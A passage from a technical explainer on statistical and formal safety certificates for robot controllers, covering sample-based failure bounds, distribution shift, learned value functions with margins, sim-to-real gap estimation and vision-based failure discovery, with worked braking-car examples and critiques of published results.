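For the car, the score could be the stopping distance from 12 m/s. With 99 stops and δ = 1%, p is 99, so the bound is the longest of the 99 distances. The next stop has a 1% chance of being the longest of all 100.

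This takes 99 runs instead of 459 because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The probability that the next stop stays within the bound varies from set to set, with distribution Beta(99, 1), and is below 99% for 37% of sets. Using the longest of 459 stops as the bound reduces that 37% to 1%, by the same calculation as before.

### What an average can hide

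The guarantee also averages over the conditions of the runs. In the town where the road is dry on 95% of days, the car needs 12 m to stop on a dry day and 18 m on a wet one. A 90% conformal bound computed from many stops there will almost certainly be 12 m, which holds on every dry day but is too short on every wet one.

A separate guarantee for every possible condition would solve this, but Lindemann and colleagues explain that it is impossible without further assumptions. If there are a few known categories, a designer can calibrate each one separately, provided each has enough runs. A designer can also divide each error by a prediction of its usual size. This widens the bound where errors tend to be large, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

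Failure counts have the same weakness. If a policy fails from every state in a corner that makes up 0.1% of the region, 459 random starts have a 63% chance of all missing that corner. Such corners are easy to miss when there are many variables. With 12 variables, the box formed by the upper half of each variable's range holds 1/4,096 of the volume, and 459 random starts have an 89% chance of all missing it.

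As with Lin and Bansal's bound for learned value functions, the certified share of the volume can differ from the share of time the robot spends there. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor navigation robot whose safety module had a certificate for 77.1% of its input range. The other 22.9% accounted for only 7.8% of the robot's steps, judging by how often its safety shield activated. In a different building, the uncertified part could account for more than 22.9% of the steps.

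### Many runs on one road

Runs must also be independent in the right sense. If a car makes all 459 stops on the same road, the designer has sampled braking 459 times but roads only once. Schnitzer and colleagues deal with this by treating each environment as a task drawn from an unknown distribution. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the policy many times in each of the sampled tasks, and compute a lower limit on its success rate in each.
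2. Count the tasks whose lower limit falls short of the required success rate.
3. Combine the count with the number of tasks, allowing for the chance that some of the lower limits are wrong.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, at least this share of new tasks will reach the required success rate." In tests that included simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, the certified shares were close to estimates from 10 million runs per environment.

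If only the next run matters, the designer can use a new random road for every run, and 459 runs without a failure give the 1% bound directly. Either way, the new road must come from the same distribution as the old ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality for future work.

### Curr-ES: enlarging a region until verification fails

So far, the region has been fixed before testing. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, let it grow together with the policy. Their method, Curr-ES, describes the region as an ellipsoid, which is easy to sample and to stretch:

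1. Approximate the robot's motion with a linear model, and compute a linear controller and a Lyapunov function for it. These give a starting ellipsoid that the linear model never leaves.
2. Draw starting states from the ellipsoid, keep a representative few, and pair each with a random sequence of disturbances. Train a neural policy on these scenarios by repeatedly trying small random changes to its weights and moving towards the changes that score better.
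3. Test the policy on new random scenarios. If it breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly, add those scenarios to the training set, train again and restart the test.
4. When a policy passes, lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid and repeat the training and testing. If no policy passes for the longer axis, return to the last one that did and stop lengthening that axis.
5. Take the axes in turn until none can grow any further.

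The second step uses an *evolution strategy* for training. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) follows the same protocol and explains one advantage of scoring whole runs over reinforcement learning, which can struggle when high control rates make successive states nearly identical.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the starting ellipsoid for a cartpole, in 4 dimensions, and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor, in 12 dimensions. The axes grew by an average factor of about 1.57 in both cases, so the difference in volume growth comes from the number of dimensions.

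The table shows how often each policy broke a safety limit in simulation. The four baselines are versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and all were trained with randomised physics.

| Policy | Cartpole, starting region | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, starting region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
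| SAC with Lyapunov-based rewards | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The zeros mean that the test found no failures, which supports a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence. The comparison also favours Curr-ES because it trained on failures found in the same regions used for the test and had far more computation. For the quadrotor, Curr-ES used about 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while each baseline used about 10 hours on one core.

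### A larger region with a weaker guarantee

The Lyapunov proof covers every state in the starting ellipsoid for all future time, but only for a linear model without disturbances. The sampled certificate for the enlarged ellipsoid uses a more realistic simulator, but it covers a limited time and allows failures from up to 1% of starts.

For the quadrotor, the original ellipsoid makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged region, which is less than that 1%. A policy could therefore fail from every state in the original ellipsoid and still satisfy the bound for the enlarged region. Only about two of every 459 random starts would fall inside the original ellipsoid, so the separate test of it, which also found no failures, is valuable.

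Repeated testing weakens the confidence too. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has almost a 1% chance of passing 459 runs. If a training loop tests 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Requiring 848 clean runs in each test would reduce that chance to below 1%. Alternatively, the designer can test the finished policy once more on scenarios the loop did not use.

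### The hardware tests with a fan

Curcio and colleagues then ran the linear controller and two Curr-ES policies on a real cartpole and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. One of the two policies had been trained with noise in its observations and actions.

On the cartpole, the noise-trained policy settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from all three starting positions, with or without the fan. The other Curr-ES policy took 14 to 20 seconds, with 20 seconds being the full length of a run. Both policies had passed the same statistical test on the same enlarged region, so the certificate did not reflect this difference in settling time.

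The quadrotor had to fly between waypoints in an indoor cage. The linear controller failed when the fan was on. The Curr-ES policy trained with noise followed the route most closely with the fan on and off, while the other Curr-ES policy flew faster but less steadily.

Policies from the first stage of training did worse, although they had passed verification on the starting region. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed the route in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. That may be right, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder starting conditions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the region's size from the effect of the extra training.

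The hardware trials measured settling times, tracking errors and rewards, but did not re-estimate the failure probability. One run without failure in each of the six cartpole conditions would show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 54%, and even that would require random starting positions. A proper test is feasible on this machine, since 459 runs of 20 seconds take just over two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the cart.

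### How far a shift can move the bound

The distance between the old and new distributions bounds how much a shift can raise the probability of failure. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Failure is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, a 1% bound on the failure probability becomes a 6% bound.

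The increase can reach the limit. Moving the car from the town with 5% wet days to the one with 40% is a shift of 0.35, and it raises the probability of failure from 15 m away by the full 35 percentage points.

Small shifts can also add up over a run. Suppose that, from every state, the distribution of the next state shifts by at most τ. One can simulate the old and new conditions side by side so that two identical runs remain identical for another step with probability at least 1 − τ. After T steps, they are still identical with probability at least (1 − τ)ᵀ, so the distributions of whole runs differ by at most

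1 − (1 − τ)ᵀ.

With τ = 0.001, this is 0.049 after 50 steps, and a 1% bound becomes 5.9%. After 1,000 steps, the length of one cartpole run, it is 0.63 and the bound is useless. A policy that corrects small deviations may do much better, but the calculation does not account for those corrections.

Total variation can also exaggerate harmless changes. If the car brakes at 5.99 m/s² instead of 6, it needs only 2 cm more to stop from 12 m/s. But without randomness in the braking, no new run exactly matches an old one, so the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible value. Comparing the scores instead of the full runs helps. If the score records only whether the car stopped in time from 15 m away, this change does not affect it.

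### Robust conformal prediction

*Robust conformal prediction* builds an allowance for the shift into the bound. The designer chooses a measure of distance and a radius, and the bound must hold for every distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution. With total variation distance, a designer who wants to cover 90% of runs after a shift of 0.05 uses the 95% quantile of the calibration scores, plus a small correction for the finite sample. If the radius is at least as large as the failure probability the designer is willing to accept, no finite bound exists.

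Total variation belongs to a family of measures called *f-divergences*. Each one averages a function f(z) over the old distribution, where z is the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, while f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which heavily penalizes making rare outcomes much more common.

When failures are rare, using the KL radius directly gives a tighter bound on the failure probability than first converting it to a total variation distance. For example, a KL radius of 0.005 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.05, which would allow a 1% failure probability to rise to 6%. Using the KL radius directly shows that the probability can rise to at most about 2.1%.

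### Reweighting the old runs

Sometimes the designer knows what changed. If only the mix of conditions differs, *importance weighting* can correct for it by giving each old run a weight equal to the new probability of its conditions divided by the old one. (Lindemann and colleagues print this ratio upside down.)

Suppose the car made 1,000 test stops in the drier town, each from 15 m away at 12 m/s. It stopped in time on the 950 dry runs and crashed on the 50 wet ones. For the wetter town, each dry run gets a weight of 0.6/0.95 = 0.63, and each wet run gets a weight of 0.4/0.05 = 8. The weighted failure rate is 40%, which is correct for the new town.

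Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The 50 wet runs carry 40% of the weight, so the 1,000 runs are only about as informative as 280 unweighted ones. Without any wet runs, weighting couldn't estimate the failure rate at all. Weighting also assumes that the car behaves the same way on a wet road in both towns, so it doesn't help if the second town's roads are more slippery.

### Statistical reachability under shift

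Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, apply robust conformal prediction to forward reachability. They aim to find a tube that contains the robot's whole trajectory with a chosen probability, even if the real system differs from the simulator:

1. Train a neural network on simulated runs to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state.
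2. Use a verification tool to enclose all the trajectories that the network can predict from the starting region.
3. Simulate new runs, and record the network's largest error in each, after scaling the errors so that different variables and times are comparable.
4. Choose a high enough quantile of these errors to allow for the shift, and widen the tube by that amount.

Using only the largest error greatly reduces the calibration data needed. For a quadcopter trajectory of 1,200 numbers, an earlier method that bounded each number separately would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs for a 99.99% guarantee. The new method needs about 10,000.

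Hashemi and colleagues created the shifts by increasing the random noise in the simulator. They tested a quadcopter with 12 state variables and an unstable oscillator with two. The table shows how often the error bound and the tube held after the shift, with and without the robust correction.

| System | Assumed shift | Measured shift | Promised coverage | Error bound, corrected | Error bound, uncorrected | Tube, corrected | Tube, uncorrected |
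|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.58% | 70.86% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.50% | 49.64% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.87% | 55.73% | 95.91% | 56.52% |

Without the correction, the oscillator's error bound held 21 percentage points less often than intended, a shortfall almost equal to the measured shift. The theory's worst case can therefore occur in practice, at least when the shift consists of extra noise, which directly increases the largest errors. With the correction, the bound held far more often than intended.

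The quadcopter's tube contained every test run even without the correction, because the reachability analysis in the second step produced a loose enough enclosure to hold them even though the error bound had failed. A designer would have no guarantee of the same result on another robot.

### Who supplies the size of the shift?

All of these corrections require a radius that the simulator can't provide. Hashemi and colleagues chose the radius and built a shifted system that stayed within it. They checked this by comparing 300,000 trajectories from the shifted system with 300,000 from the original. On a real quadcopter, 300,000 five-second flights would take more than 17 days of flying.

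Anyone with that much data from the new conditions would hardly need the old certificate, since 459 of those flights could support a new one. In general, total variation is usually harder to measure than the new failure rate, because it is the largest change in the probability of any event, and failure is only one event.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the unknown part of the shift by having the robot observe a quantity such as traffic density as it moves among pedestrians or vehicles. A generative model trained on data from varied conditions produces synthetic runs for the current density, and the planner uses them to calibrate its safety margins. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on a fixed set of data.

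The radius now only has to cover the gap between the generative model and reality, which should be smaller than the gap between two kinds of traffic. But someone still has to supply the radius. If drivers become more aggressive while traffic density stays the same, the clue doesn't change and the old radius may be too small.

### Testing again in the new conditions

The alternative is to run the finished system in the new conditions and count its failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) show in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* why this can be necessary even when the surroundings stay the same. They simulated a car overtaking on a two-way road, with a basic controller that ignored other vehicles. A safety filter switched to a learned safe policy whenever a learned value function classified the next state as unsafe.

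The value function could overestimate safety, so Tabbara and colleagues measured by how much on 10,000 calibration states. They then added a conformal margin that made the filter switch to the safe policy earlier. Switching earlier changed which states the car visited, so the calibration states no longer represented them. The safe policy also had to take over in states that were rare in its training.

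As a result, a larger margin did not reliably make the car safer. Five value functions were trained from different random starting weights. The car had violations in 22% of 50 runs with the value function that had the largest margin, and in 2% with the one that had the smallest. With the basic controller alone, it had violations in 46%.

Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five into an ensemble. The basic controller keeps driving as long as at least one member rates the next state as safe after subtracting its margin. Otherwise, the member with the highest rating takes over. The better version of the ensemble, which chooses again at every step, had violations in 4% of runs, compared with an average of 8% for its members. The ensemble protected the car from the worst member, but one overoptimistic member can still delay the switch away from the basic controller.

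The complete system is certified by drawing new starting states from the deployment distribution, running the final filter from each, and applying the Beta(N − k, k + 1) formula. The derivation sets the conformal level after counting the failures, which the standard theorem does not allow, but the formula is still valid as a Clopper–Pearson bound. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which supports only the claim, with 99% confidence, that its failure probability is below 16%. The best single member had one violation in 50 runs, too small a difference to show that it is safer than the ensemble.

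Retesting in the new conditions removes the need to guess the size of the shift, and it can support much stronger claims. If the assumed total variation shift is 0.05, no number of simulated runs can certify a failure probability below 5%, while 459 runs without a failure in the new conditions certify a probability of at most 1%. However, Tabbara and colleagues tested only in simulation, where collisions do no harm. On a real road, every failure is a crash, and the designer has to repeat the test whenever the conditions change again.

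## How far a certificate survives a change in the dynamics

A designer who has a value function can calculate how much of the safe region a given change in the dynamics removes, without retesting the robot in the new conditions and letting it fail there. The calculation requires a bound on how far the real motion departs from the model, and finding that bound is usually the harder part.

### From an error in the model to a loss of margin

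On a dry road, the braking car's value function is V = d − v²/12, and full braking keeps it constant. In the rain, the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so under full braking V changes at the rate

−v + (v/6) × 4 = −v(1 − 4/6) = −v/3.

The car therefore loses 1 m of margin for every 3 m it travels. It needs 18 m to stop from 12 m/s, so it loses 6 m in all, which is how far the boundary moves. A car 15 m from the wall has a margin of +3 m according to the dry-road function, but its true margin is −3 m.

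The same reasoning applies to other robots. Suppose the real system's Hamiltonian, the best rate of change of V that the controller can secure, is never more than ε below the model's. The real robot then loses at most ε of margin per second beyond what the model predicts, so over a horizon of τ seconds

V_real ≥ V_model − ετ.

Every state with a modelled value above ετ is still safe. Subtracting ετ from V_model leaves its slopes with respect to the state unchanged and lowers ∂V/∂τ by ε, which is enough to offset the error in the Hamiltonian. Both terms of the variational inequality are then zero or less for the real system, which makes V_model − ετ a *subsolution*, and a subsolution can never exceed the true value function.

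The bound is crude because it uses the largest error everywhere. For the car, the error is v/3, which peaks at 4 m/s when the speed is 12 m/s. Over the three seconds the car takes to stop in the rain, the bound allows for a loss of 12 m, twice the actual loss. Over a ten-second horizon it allows for 40 m, even though the car is stationary for the last seven seconds.

### ConDR: training with a margin

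Givens and colleagues build this allowance into the training of a neural value function. Their method, ConDR, modifies DeepReach, which penalises positive and negative residuals equally and therefore has no preference for cautious errors. ConDR writes the value function as

V(x, τ) = g(x) − τ · S(x, τ),

where S is a network output that is always positive. V can then never exceed the present margin g, whatever the network's weights are. The network still has to learn the other half of the variational inequality, which concerns the residual r = ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V). The main training loss is

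max(0, r + ε),

which is zero wherever r is at or below −ε.

A network can satisfy this loss by classifying every state as unsafe. That happened on Air3D, the aircraft pursuit game, when Givens and colleagues used the one-sided loss alone, with ε set to zero. The safety filter then overrode the evader constantly, and 34.8% of runs ended in a collision, about twice as many as with no filter. (A value function that is low everywhere probably gives the controller little idea of which way to turn.)

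ConDR therefore adds a second loss, the smaller of |r + ε| and g − V. This loss is zero only if the residual is exactly −ε or the robot's worst moment is the present, so V cannot fall lower than necessary. A third loss, with a small weight, penalizes residuals far below −ε.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the problem with the margin lies between V − ετ and V, so it never labels an unsafe state as safe. For changed dynamics, they prove that if the trained network keeps the residual r at or below −ε everywhere under the model, and the real Hamiltonian differs from the model's by at most ε, then the real residual is at most −ε + ε = 0, and the learned unsafe set contains the real system's unsafe set.

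A margin of 4 m/s keeps the car safe on the wet road at speeds up to 12 m/s. With this margin and a three-second horizon, the exact solution puts the boundary at 24 m for a car moving at 12 m/s, which is 6 m more than the car needs on the wet road.

### What the margin achieved in tests

In the six-variable version of Air3D, ConDR labelled 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. But it labelled 0.65% of safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's share. The table shows how often vehicles collided when each network served as a safety filter. MADR is a version of DeepReach that also trains on approximate values from model predictive control.

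| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, pursuer turns towards evader | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Six-variable version, safe starts, pursuer turns towards evader | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Six-variable version, safe starts, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
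| Three vehicles, nine variables, unchecked starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, unchecked starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

ConDR's filter intervened about as often as the others, except on the quadrotor, where it intervened on 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach's. Raising DeepReach's safety threshold can also eliminate the collisions on Air3D, but its filter then intervenes at least 60% more often than ConDR's.

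The 7.8% collision rate from safe starts is still high for a method with a safety theorem. Some of those starts may lie in the extra band of states that ConDR labels unsafe, where the theorem guarantees nothing about the controller. Errors in the trained network could account for the rest.

To test changed dynamics, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter kept using the original speeds. They trained networks with ε values of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each network's collision rate stayed roughly the same until M reached about ε, then rose. The network with no margin (ε = 0) deteriorated almost as fast as DeepReach. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets fell roughly in proportion to ε.

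These results fit the theorem, but the numerical match between M and ε depends on units, because M is a relative change in speed and ε is a rate at which the margin falls. If both aircraft fly at speed s and V changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the Hamiltonian error can be as large as 2sM. A designer therefore can't assume that setting ε to 0.1 covers a 10% change in speed on another robot.

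The downside of a margin also depends on scale. In these tests, which use a horizon of 1, a margin of 0.10 can push the boundary out by roughly 0.10, while the collision radius is only 0.25.

### Every state, or only the sampled ones

The theorem requires the residual condition to hold at every state and horizon, but training checks only about 65,000 random points at a time. This difference matters for the network described in the section on learned value functions, which overestimated the car's margin by 1 m. Its residual averaged only about 0.08 but reached 1 at standstill. A bound based on the average residual would miss most of the error that a bound based on the maximum allows for.

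Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points per system. ConDR's residual was positive at 1% to 3% of them, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and MADR. They then calculated a limit (0.158 for the quadrotor) that holds over 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence, and moved the boundary accordingly. The remaining 1% can contain errors of any size, so Givens and colleagues describe the result as an estimate, not a formal certificate.

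Training errors also reduce the margin for changes in the dynamics. If the residual at some state is −0.01 when the target was −0.02, only half the margin remains there. A residual just below zero passes the sampled check but leaves almost no margin.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, replace the samples with a proof. They show that if a network's starting values are within ε₁ of the correct ones and its residual is within ε₂ of zero everywhere, its value at horizon τ is wrong by at most

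ε₁ + ε₂τ.

A training error therefore accumulates over the horizon the same way an error in the dynamics does. The solver dReal searches the whole domain for a point that breaks either limit. If it finds one, training resumes with extra samples near that point.

Solanki and colleagues tried this on a double integrator with a horizon of 1 and a network of just 16 hidden neurons. Certifying a total error of 0.30 took 23 minutes. The solver found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After three minutes of further training, it certified 0.27 in 46 minutes and 0.243 in another 92 minutes. Further training could not reach 0.219.

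An error of 0.243 is large, since the function that describes the initial set is only −0.5 at the set's centre. ConDR's networks have three layers of 512 neurons, far more than this solver could handle in a comparable time. A network that meets ConDR's condition everywhere may exist, but no one has verified one of that size.

### Measuring the mismatch

The results above take the size of the mismatch as given. It is easiest to calculate when the mismatch is between two models the designer already has, such as a simple one used for the safety analysis and a detailed one of the robot. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) transfers a control barrier function from the simple model to the detailed one. For each state of the detailed model, the method finds the closest state of the simple model, takes the barrier's value there, and subtracts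 a margin that grows with the remaining difference.

A test of the idea used a simulated quadrotor and a barrier designed for a point mass that can accelerate in any direction. The filter steered the quadrotor around obstacles that its planned path would have hit. However, the closest point-mass state always had exactly the quadrotor's position and velocity. The difference between the two states, and therefore the margin, was zero, so the flight did not test how well the margin absorbs a mismatch.

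The proof also has a gap because it assumes that every action satisfies the simple model's barrier condition, while a control barrier function guarantees only that some action does. A point mass can accelerate away from an obstacle at once, but a quadrotor has to tilt first, so the filter might find no suitable thrust.

When the more accurate system is a simulator with unknown equations, the designer has to measure how much the model differs from it. A *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u) bounds how far the model's next state can be from the simulator's after one step, for each state x and action u. For example, in a tenth of a second of full braking, the dry-road model predicts that the car slows by 0.6 m/s, but on a wet road it slows by only 0.4 m/s, a gap of 0.2 m/s. When the car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap is zero because wet tyres can still deliver that much. A single bound for all actions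 would therefore overstate the model's error for a policy that brakes gently.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, estimate the function in four steps:

1. Choose sample states and actions so that no possible state or action is far from a sample.
2. Run the model and the simulator for one step from every combination, and record the differences.
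3. Train a network to stay above all the recorded differences while keeping its largest output as low as possible.
4. Add a constant to cover the points between samples, based on how quickly the differences and the network's output can change.

The designer can then treat the simulator as the model plus a bounded disturbance, and apply any method that handles one.

For a wheeled robot that can also drive sideways, the learned gap was at most 0.11 m per 0.3-second time step. With Sangeerth and Jagtap's reported constants, the fourth step of the method adds about 0.2 m, so most of the disturbance bound comes from the spacing of the samples rather than observed differences. The robot can move only 0.3 m per time step along each axis. Halving the spacing would require 16 times as many combinations, and the original data collection and optimisation already took about a day and a half. The guarantee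 also depends on constants that they estimate from data.

### When the simulator is random

A deterministic gap function assumes that the simulator always does the same thing from the same state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed with such a function for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They ran it 1,000 times from one starting position in the Gazebo simulator, which includes random variation, and the robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs.

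The new version bounds the gap between the model's next state and the simulator's *average* next state, which they estimate from 1,000 repetitions of each state-action pair. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours. A controller designed with the new gap had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start. By the reasoning in the section on sampling, this supports a failure probability below about 0.5% with 99% confidence, for that start and that simulator.

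The formal guarantee is weaker than the test result. Sangeerth and colleagues state that the average trajectory meets the specification with a 95.95% guarantee, but individual runs can be unsafe even when the average is safe. In the town where it rains on 5% of days, the car's average stopping distance from 12 m/s is 12.3 m. A car that starts braking 15 m away is therefore safe on average, even though it crashes every time it rains. The 95.95% also comes from an inequality applied to one state and action at a time, so it isn't the probability that the gap bound holds throughout a run.

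Both methods measure the distance to a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements against a real robot for future work.

### Models that enclose real measurements

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware data. A model is *reachset-conformant* if, for the same starting state and inputs, the set of outputs it predicts contains every output the real system can produce. If the predicted set stays outside the failure set, the real system's outputs do too.

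No one can measure every possible output, so Lützow and colleagues require the model's predicted sets to contain all the recorded ones. They first fit an ordinary model, then add uncertain terms where it may be wrong. A linear program finds limits for these terms that keep the predicted sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement.

Conformant modelling was tested on a car brake mounted on a test bench. All eight tests applied the brake from 100 km/h at the same commanded pressure, but the disc was dry, wet or previously corroded, and its temperature varied. A single ordinary model fitted the pressure data badly, with a mean squared error roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to each test separately. A conformant model built from six of the tests enclosed the data from those six and from the two not used to build it.

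Two successes are weak evidence, and the theory adds little with so few tests. The expected probability that the model encloses a new test is at least

1 − (number of fitted parameters)/(number of tests + 1).

With six limits fitted to six tests, the guarantee is only 14%, even without counting the ordinary model's parameters, which came from the same data. A 99% guarantee would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. The new test must also come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Every test used the same commanded pressure, so the data support no guarantee for lighter braking.

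When Lützow and colleagues then changed the software by doubling a gain in the pressure controller, the brake pressure rose faster between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds than the old model's limits allowed. They used one new test to update the limits, which had to keep at least 99% of their previous size. One limit grew from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. Until there are test data from the changed system, an engineer can widen the limits by judgement, but without a statistical guarantee.

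Leaving the predicted set invalidates the old safety proof, but it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a brake that builds pressure faster should stop the car sooner, which helps if there is a wall ahead but may be dangerous if there is a lorry behind.

Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models of parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. If a machine has five parts with three variants each, engineers can analyse 15 part variants instead of 243 complete machines. When a part comes from a new supplier, they need new measurements of that part only. The combined model is usually more cautious than one fitted to the whole machine, because it does not include how errors in different parts are related.

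### Certificates that account for the disturbance from the start

An existing certificate may not hold under the designer's disturbance set. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) study the *safe robust domain of attraction*. This is the set of states from which the system stays within its safety limits and converges to its target under every sequence of disturbances from a known set.

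One study compared neural Lyapunov functions trained with and without disturbances. The training with disturbances simulated 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences from each sampled state and scored all the outcomes together. Random sequences can miss the worst case, so the verifier α,β-CROWN then checked every state and disturbance in the relevant range.

When Serry and colleagues ignored disturbances during verification, the networks trained without disturbances gave the largest regions. When they verified against the full disturbance set, those networks gave no certifiable region in two of three examples: a power system with uncertain damping, and a rotating rod whose pivot could be up to 4% of the rod's length from its expected position. The networks trained with disturbances gave the largest certified regions in all three examples. The ellipsoidal regions from quadratic Lyapunov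 functions were still reasonable in every example.

The parking car from the section on certificates is an example. Each second, the policy moves the car by 1.5 times its offset e from the parking spot. The function L = e² certified starts up to 2 m from the wall. The function that equals e on the far side of the spot and 1.8|e| on the near side certified starts up to 2.8 m from the wall.

If the wheels may carry the car up to 10% too far, the next offset can be −0.65e. The second function can then rise from e to 1.17e in one step from any state on the far side, so it certifies nothing. L = e² still falls at every step and certifies 2 m. The car actually parks safely from anywhere within about 2.5 m.

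In this example, the proof fails even though most of the safe region remains. The same may be true of Serry and colleagues' two failures, since the systems were the same whichever network they used for certification. The larger certificate leaves little margin for L to decrease, so it fails once the wheels overshoot by 3.7%, whereas L = e² tolerates an overshoot of up to 33%.

Training for disturbances took more computation. For the rod, scoring the sampled states took 684 seconds instead of 0.9, although training and verification took about as long for both kinds of network.

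### When the disturbance set is too large

A wider disturbance set covers more conditions but certifies a smaller region. For example, extending the car's certificate from wet roads to ice moves the boundary at 12 m/s from 18 m to 36 m.

The region can also vanish. On an icy road that slopes down towards the wall at more than about 12 degrees, the tyres cannot hold the car against gravity. Even a stationary car slides, so no starting distance is safe over a long enough horizon. If the disturbance set includes that hill, the certificate covers no states, even for a car that only drives on flat, dry roads.

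A loose estimate of the mismatch can have the same effect even without a hill. Sangeerth and colleagues' bound for the TurtleBot allows an error of about 0.112 m per 0.01-second step, in which the robot can move at most 0.01 m. If an error that large always pushed in the worst direction, no controller could hold the robot in place. The 1,000 collision-free runs are therefore good evidence for the controller but not for the bound.

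A robot may tolerate far more than its designer can certify. For example, Curcio and colleagues' noise-trained policies kept working in front of a fan, but those flights do not extend a worst-case certificate to windy conditions without a bound on the fan's effect. A designer can keep the set of dynamics that a certificate must cover small by certifying dry, wet and icy roads separately, or by having the robot estimate its margin as it drives. Either way, the robot has to recognise a change in grip while it still has room to stop.

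## When the robot's observations leave the training data

A robot can use a safe region defined by distance and speed only if it can measure both. On a dry road the braking car's margin is d − v²/12, so any error in the measured distance causes an equal error in the margin. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s, but its camera system estimates the distance as 14 m. The computed margin is +2 m, but the true margin is −2 m, and the car will hit the wall at almost 5 m/s even under full braking.

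If the designer knows that the error never exceeds 4 m, subtracting 4 m from every reading restores the guarantee, but the robot can then use less of the road. Networks that estimate distance from images rarely have a known error limit. Their errors may be small on images like the training data and large on others, and they vary with the light, the background and the robot's position.

### Finding the images that cause a failure

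Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for such errors in a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

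Nobody has an equation for what a camera will show, but a grid solver for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability needs the robot's motion only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore proceeded as follows:

1. Lay a grid with 101 points per variable over sideways position, position along the runway and heading.
2. At each of the million or so points, render the camera image in a flight simulator, run the network on it and record the steering command.
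3. Compute the backward reachable tube of the failure set, using the recorded commands instead of the best possible ones.
4. Simulate runs from states inside the tube and inspect the images along the way.

The procedure took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs many new images.

In the morning, the tube was unusually large around one part of the runway because the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same start. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find this failure.

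At night, the unsafe region near the marking shrank because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. Farther along, the unsafe region grew because darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft ran off the runway from starts near the left edge that were safe in the morning.

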